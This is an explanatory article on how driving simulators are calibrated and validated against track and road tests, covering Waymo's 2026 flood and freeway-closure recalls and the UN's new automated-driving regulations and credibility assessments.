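Adjusting several values at once is riskier because their errors can cancel. Suppose the real car has a detection delay of 0.4 s and brakes at 7 m/s². A simulator with a delay of 0.47 s and braking of 7.5 m/s² gives almost the same stopping distance at 15 m/s, but at 25 m/s the simulated car stops 1.2 m too early. Tests at 15 m/s alone would miss this error, so engineers should check the calibration on physical runs that they did not use to set the values. The small car's steering may be an example of a calibration that fits only some conditions. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the simulator was calibrated on right turns, which would explain why its left turns were so much worse.

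Swift, a racing drone that researchers from the University of Zurich and Intel described in *Nature* in 2023, is an example of successful calibration. Its neural-network controller learned to race in simulation. The researchers then flew the physical drone around the course and recorded how its movement and position estimates differed from the simulator's predictions. They added models of these differences to the simulator and trained the controller further. The physical drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

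Simulated training clearly carried over to the real drone, but winning races requires much less reliability than carrying passengers. Eight of Swift's ten losses followed a collision, four with a gate and four with the opponent. The corrections also came from flights on the same course, so they provide little evidence of how the drone would fly elsewhere.

Image translation uses a neural network trained to make simulated camera images look real while keeping the road and objects in place. The survey found 12 studies that used generative adversarial networks to create or translate sensor data, and 14 that used diffusion models to generate or refine sensor data or traffic.

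Like a world model, a translation network trained on few images of people in dark coats may brighten the coat, which makes the test too easy, or blur the person into the background, which makes it too hard. A tester can check for this by comparing object positions before and after translation, and by testing whether the driving network detects people at about the same distance in translated and real images. Translation also does not correct the simulator's errors in braking and steering.

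### Correcting many simulated runs with a few physical ones

A simulator does not have to be perfectly accurate to save physical tests. If its errors are fairly consistent, a tester can measure them in a small number of paired runs and correct the rest. Suppose the tester wants to know how far short of the pedestrian the car stops on average. The tester runs n situations both on the track and in the simulator, and simulates many more. The corrected estimate is

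R = r + β(S − s),

where r is the average distance in the track runs, s is the average in the simulated versions of those same runs, and S is the average over all the other simulated runs. The factor β describes how much the real distance tends to change when the simulated one changes by 1 m.

Suppose the car stops 2.6 m short on average in 20 track runs and 3.0 m short in their simulated versions, while the average in 10,000 other simulated runs is 3.2 m. The 20 situations were therefore slightly harder than usual, and with β = 1 the corrected estimate is 2.8 m. If the simulator overestimated every distance by another metre, S and s would both rise by a metre and the estimate would not change.

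The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the real and simulated distances. With the best β and many simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times the variance from the track runs alone. With a correlation of 0.9, 20 track runs give as much precision as about 105 would without the simulator. With a correlation of 0.5, they give as much as about 27 would. This technique, called control variates, requires the paired situations to be a random sample of the situations being simulated. The survey mentions a method called Sim2Val that applies it to driving.

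Rare failures are harder to correct, because a simulated pass can hide a real failure. The real failure probability is

P(real failure) = P(simulated failure) × P(real failure, given a simulated failure) + P(simulated pass) × P(real failure, given a simulated pass).

The figures from the Concord track give 0.02 × 5/8 + 0.98 × 1/15, or about 1.3% + 6.5% = 7.8%. This is not a fair estimate for that car, because Fremont and colleagues chose many of the passing tests from close to the failures. But it does show that simulated passes are so common that even a small share of wrong ones can account for most of the real failures. The share of wrong passes is also very uncertain, since one unsafe run in 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 32%. A tester who wants to estimate the failure rate should therefore spend most of the track time on randomly chosen passes.

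Testers can also check whether a simulator's failure rate is close to the real one before relying on it. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example with 17 near misses in 500 road situations (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but these data give only 83%. Running 4,000 simulations, with 102 near misses, raises the confidence to 91%.

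Running more simulations cannot reduce the uncertainty much because most of it comes from the road data. The standard error is 0.8 percentage points for the road data and 0.3 for the first 2,000 simulations. In the example, the developers improve the simulator until it passes the check, then run 50,000 simulations and get a rate of 2.83%, give or take 0.15 points. But a simulator can pass the check when its rate differs from the road rate by up to 2 points, so the road rate could be roughly 0.7% to 5%.

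The check would be almost useless for crashes, because five hundred road situations would probably contain no crash and a simulator in which cars never crash would then match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues recognise this and say that trust in a simulator also has to come from evidence about its physical models and about how carefully its developers built it.

### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

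Waymo issued two recalls in 2026 over situations that a driving company would expect to meet. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in May with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, in San Antonio according to TTNews. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at a lower speed.

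The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes. This reduced the chance of encountering a flood but did not correct how the car responds to one. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April when cars drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and began installing new software on 16 June.

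The filings do not mention simulation, so they give no basis for blaming the simulator for these failures. Waymo had also presented a video of a simulated flood in February, two months before the San Antonio event. It showed furniture floating in a flooded suburban cul-de-sac. The video shows that Waymo could simulate a flood, but not that it had tested one on a 40 mph road or that the simulated water produced realistic sensor readings.

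The real car in the San Antonio event detected the water but then responded wrongly, so better images alone would probably not have prevented the event. Engineers may never have simulated a flood on a fast road, their pass rule may have accepted slowing down, or the simulated car may have stopped when the real one did not. Only the last explanation involves an inaccurate simulator. A pass rule for floods is hard to write because a car that stops for every puddle would block traffic, and the depth of water is hard to judge from its surface.

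The construction-zone filing gives two causes, which may have occurred together. Some cars may have failed to recognise the zone, while others gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. A simulated test with only cones and an empty road could reveal the first problem. To find the second, a tester would have to add another hazard, such as a slow vehicle in the open lane.

The recalls are good evidence that Waymo's release process, which includes simulation, allowed behaviour that the company later judged to be a safety defect. They do not show how often the cars handled floods or roadworks correctly, or how many other faults simulation caught before release. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway events.

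The June software did not end the problem, and in November California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that, according to the state, three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo announced two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a remedy.

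The available reports do not establish whether the November failures had the same cause as the earlier ones. A fix that works on a replay of the original event may not work when the cones, signs or traffic are different. Developers can test for this by simulating many variations of each known failure and hiding some from the engineers who write the fix. They can then repeat a few of the hidden variations on a closed track, where it is easy to place cones across a lane.

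## How simulation evidence is used in approval

An authority that approves self-driving cars cannot repeat a developer's millions of simulated runs, and it can make little use of the results unless it knows how accurate the simulator is. Developers therefore submit simulation results as part of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

### Where a simulated result fits in a safety case

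A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians." The developer divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. In the braking example, a narrow claim could be that the car stops for a pedestrian standing in its lane, and the evidence could be 10,000 simulated encounters without a collision.

By the formula for failure-free tests, those runs give 95% confidence that the simulated car fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 encounters. The figure applies to the real car only if several other claims are true.

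| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated encounters resemble those on the road | Driving logs, crash records | The logs contain few people in dark coats |
| The simulator is accurate enough for this use | The same tests on a track and in simulation | The real brakes are weaker |
| The pass rule describes safe behaviour | Crash data, review by outside engineers | A car passes if it slows down for a flooded road but drives on |
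| The tested software is the software on sale | Version records | A later update adds 0.2 s of delay |
| The results include every run | Complete logs | The developer discarded flaky failures |

Track tests mainly support the claim about accuracy and do little for the claim about how common each kind of encounter is.

*Assessing a Safety Case* (2026), a paper from the engineering society SAE, proposes judging each claim partly by whether the developer has a written procedure for the work and whether it followed that procedure. A simulator can do well on both criteria and still be inaccurate, for example if the procedure requires too few track runs.

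### Two UN rules with similar names

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum held two votes because countries belong to two separate agreements on vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN documents on vehicle regulation, lists the numbers of the two rules.

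| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Vote | Unanimous, with more than half of 62 parties taking part | 13 countries in favour, including the US, Canada and China |
| Effect | One country approves a vehicle and the others accept the approval | Each country decides what to put into its own law |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Adopted, but with no direct legal force |

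The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. The regulation will enter into force six months after that date, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a much earlier date, about a month after the vote, which does not match the formal notice.

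The Global Technical Regulation works more slowly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement should start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and explain in writing if it cannot. The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until 31 July 2027.

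GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that China has told the UN its national regulation follows the draft but adds more detailed provisions. In the EU, publication in the Official Journal will complete the adoption of Regulation No. 185, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026).

### What a manufacturer has to show

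Many older vehicle rules specify a test and a pass mark, such as a maximum braking distance. The new rules for automated driving systems (ADS) do this much less. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the new rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release.

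Manufacturers have to combine virtual, track and road tests. Simulation can cover thousands of variations of a situation, a closed track can check some of them with real brakes and sensors, and public roads can produce situations nobody thought to simulate. The manufacturer runs these tests and has to show that each test environment is suitable. The authority then judges the evidence and, as Sidley describes, may require demonstrations, audits or more tests.

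The authority's assessor also runs or witnesses some tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) summarises a European Commission text under which the assessor chooses scenarios based on the system, its operational design domain and the safety case. These tests may be virtual if the simulator can handle them. Virtual tests in the manufacturer's own simulator can reveal faults in the driving software, but not that the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones.

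A few randomly chosen track tests could easily miss cases that the simulator wrongly passes, so an assessor does better to choose cases close to the pass/fail threshold.

Audits cover the manufacturer's safety management, meaning how it finds hazards, assigns responsibility and handles changes. Sidley describes periodic independent audits, internal and external, throughout the system's life. Audits can reveal that nobody reviewed a change to the simulator, but even a well-run company can have an inaccurate simulator.

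After release, manufacturers must monitor their cars, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. The monitoring data can also be used to test the simulator. Suppose simulation predicts ten near misses a month for a new fleet, and the cars record 25. If the prediction were correct, a count that high would occur by chance about once in 20,000 months, so either the simulated traffic or the simulated car is probably wrong. The manufacturer would learn this long before it had enough crashes to measure a crash rate.

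Near misses are only useful if they indicate danger. In October, the European Commission presented the drafting group with research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large US driving study. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These are fairly good scores for simple measures, but they come from human drivers, and an automated car may crash in situations where both measures look normal.

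### A credibility assessment step by step

The UN rules require a credibility assessment, a documented check that a simulator is accurate enough for the claim it supports. The EU has required one since 2022 under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, its approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The EU assessment covers what the simulator can do, how closely its results match measurements, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the system under test.

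The braking example, again with invented numbers, shows how such an assessment might go. The manufacturer first states the simulator's intended use, which is to predict how far short of a standing pedestrian the car stops on a straight, dry road in daylight, from initial speeds of 10 to 18 m/s. An error in this prediction could hide a fatal collision, so the accuracy requirement has to be strict.

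Next, the manufacturer lists the simulator's known limits. Suppose nobody has checked its wet-road model or its images at dusk, and its clock stops while the camera network computes. The manufacturer can correct for the stopped clock by adding the delay measured on the car's real computer. It leaves rain and dusk out of the claim and has to find other evidence for them. *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), a late amendment to the Global Technical Regulation, made this step explicit by requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, which is the simulator together with the models and software connected to it. The step is much harder with a world model, because nobody can list in advance which details it will draw incorrectly.

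The manufacturer should set the acceptable error before looking at any track results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever error the simulator has. Here the manufacturer passes a simulated run only if the car stops at least 1.5 m short of the pedestrian, so the simulator can overstate the gap by up to 1.5 m without hiding a collision.

For the comparison with physical data, engineers run 20 tests on a track with a dummy and repeat them in the simulator. None of the 20 may have served to calibrate it. The real car stops 2.6 m short on average and the simulated one 3.0 m, so the simulator overstates the gap by 0.4 m. The difference varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. If the differences follow a normal distribution, then with 95% confidence at least 99% of them are below

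0.4 + 3.295 × 0.3 = 1.39 m.

The factor 3.295 comes from standard tables for 20 measurements. It would be 2.33 if the true average and standard deviation were known. The result is within 1.5 m, so the simulator passes. With a standard deviation of 0.4 m, the result would be 1.72 m, and the manufacturer would have to improve the simulator, demand a larger gap or narrow the intended use.

With the safety margin, the stricter pass rule rejects some safe detection delays. In the original example, delays of up to 0.595 s are safe, but the rule rejects any above about 0.495 s. The remaining 1% of runs is also a weakness, because the claimed failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. An unusually large error hides a collision only when the simulated car also stopped close to the 1.5 m limit, so the manufacturer has to show that few runs ended that close.

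In the last step, version control, the manufacturer records which versions of the simulator, the vehicle model and the driving software produced each result. If an engineer later changes the simulated braking from 7 to 7.5 m/s², the simulated gap at 15 m/s grows by 1.07 m and the limit on the error rises to about 2.46 m. The old track comparison then no longer supports the simulator, even though every earlier document is still correct for the old version.

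The Dutch vehicle authority, the European Commission's research centre and Siemens started working together in October 2022 to practise applying each step of the framework to automated valet parking, and wrote a handbook based on the results. Parking is a fairly easy case because the cars move slowly in a limited area. Siemens sells simulation software, so it has an interest in authorities accepting simulated tests.

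### Aviation and medical devices

Aviation authorities accept simulation in place of some physical tests but are still working out how to approve learned components. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety treats networks with fixed weights separately from those that keep learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance for machine learning in stages, then proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025. Both agencies are starting with less critical uses.

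The FAA's position on simulation is clearer for conventional parts. A manufacturer that has crash-tested an aircraft seat can use a validated computer model to show that a modified version also complies. Here simulation replaces repeat physical tests of designs close to one that has already passed. A retrained network rarely fits this pattern, and the simulated failure estimate for the runway-detecting network only supplemented the usual certification evidence.

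The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 final guidance on the credibility of computational models in medical device submissions comes closest to the step-by-step assessment above. A manufacturer states the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. It then judges the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. If a model is the only evidence that an implant will not overheat in an MRI scanner, it needs much stronger support than a model that only helps engineers choose which implant to test in the laboratory.

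A model with enough supporting evidence can replace some bench or animal tests, as the UVA/Padova simulator did for insulin controllers, but a new treatment normally still needs human trials. The guidance covers models built from physical or biological equations and excludes models that consist only of machine learning. A learned simulator of a patient would therefore need a different justification.

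### Who should check the simulator

Carmakers argue that authorities should set safety goals and leave the methods to the manufacturer. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the US car industry, supported the Global Technical Regulation but called its simulation requirements "extremely prescriptive", because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. It also complained that the draft gave no benchmark for when validation is sufficient. These objections are compatible, since a rule can specify paperwork in detail without making clear what results are required. The second objection is stronger, because a manufacturer can easily document its engineers' qualifications but can't plan its tests without knowing how much error an authority will accept.

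The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) asked NHTSA to require independent review of safety cases and to publish summaries that leave out trade secrets. A manufacturer knows its simulator best and owns most of the data, so it has to do most of the validation. But it gains from a favourable result, and it makes many small choices, such as which track runs to count, that can bias the comparison between simulated and track results.

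An authority can check a simulator without understanding all its code, even if outside testers lack the technical capacity to judge these systems in complex traffic, as the Alliance reasonably worries. It could ask the manufacturer to submit predictions for 30 track tests, then choose and run ten of them. The manufacturer could not adjust the simulator to fit the results, and the authority would need only a track, a dummy and accurate measurements.

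Mutual recognition makes the authorities' competence more important, because a car that one authority approves on the basis of a poor simulator can then be sold in other countries whose own experts never examined the evidence. Switzerland asked whether the draft UN Regulation's competence requirements for authorities also applied to countries that accept another country's approval. The United Kingdom replied that they apply only to the country that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). Countries will have to rely on shared guidance and on reports of problems after release.

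The UK has considered letting a supplier get separate approval for a driving system that several carmakers install. This would avoid repeated audits, but the UK's own paper lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility as risks. A simulator validated with one car's brakes and camera positions may also be inaccurate for another car.

### Whether the rules are too general

The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules but does not regard them as proof that the technology is safe. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, called them the beginning of an evolving framework and said the "true test" would come from operational experience.

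Supporters reply that the flexibility is deliberate. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads safe autonomy research at the University of Warwick and worked on the rules, says their key features are the safety case and continuous learning from deployments. In the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Khastgir also says that scientific evidence underpinned the decisions, and expects the UK to be among the first countries to apply the rules. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the proposal, told the news agency AFP that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety".

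The rules require a car to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, but this general wording leaves important decisions open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed explanation that would let manufacturers choose how to apply the standard. Fixed tests would also have drawbacks, because developers could train their software to pass a published list, and a list written for today's cars would soon be out of date.

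In the braking example, the choice of imaginary driver could decide the result. A driver who travels at 15 m/s and reacts in 0.75 s hits the pedestrian at 5.7 m/s. A car with a detection delay of 0.7 s does better, hitting them at 4.7 m/s. But a more careful driver might have slowed to 12 m/s near parked vans and would have stopped more than 5 m short. One manufacturer could present the same simulated collision as a pass and another as a failure, and both could call their imaginary driver competent and careful.

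The FIA and the supporters agree that regulators must revise the rules in light of road experience, so they disagree less than they appear to. Deciding what to do before there is much experience is harder. A manufacturer with 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need five and a half years without a death to reach the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. Until then, its approval rests largely on the safety case, much of which depends on simulation. Authorities could defend early approvals more easily if they limited the number of cars and the conditions in which they drive until the first monitoring reports had confirmed the simulator's predictions.

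In March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 should enter into force, the UN forum plans to adopt guidance meant to make the rules more precise. The UK has also found that some requirements in the regulation have no matching assessment instructions, and that some assessment instructions don't correspond to any requirement. A second phase of work will return to testing and simulator credibility, with draft amendments due by January 2029.

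That phase will also cover end-to-end systems, in which one network does all the driving. Japan has raised concerns that their behaviour is hard to reproduce and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. A developer of such a system cannot easily split its safety case into separate claims about perception and braking, so more of the argument depends on tests of the whole car. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI by auditing how companies manage data, training and changes, so that updated models would not each need a new approval. That would suit companies that retrain their networks often, but an audit of the process could miss a retrained network that no longer detects some pedestrians.
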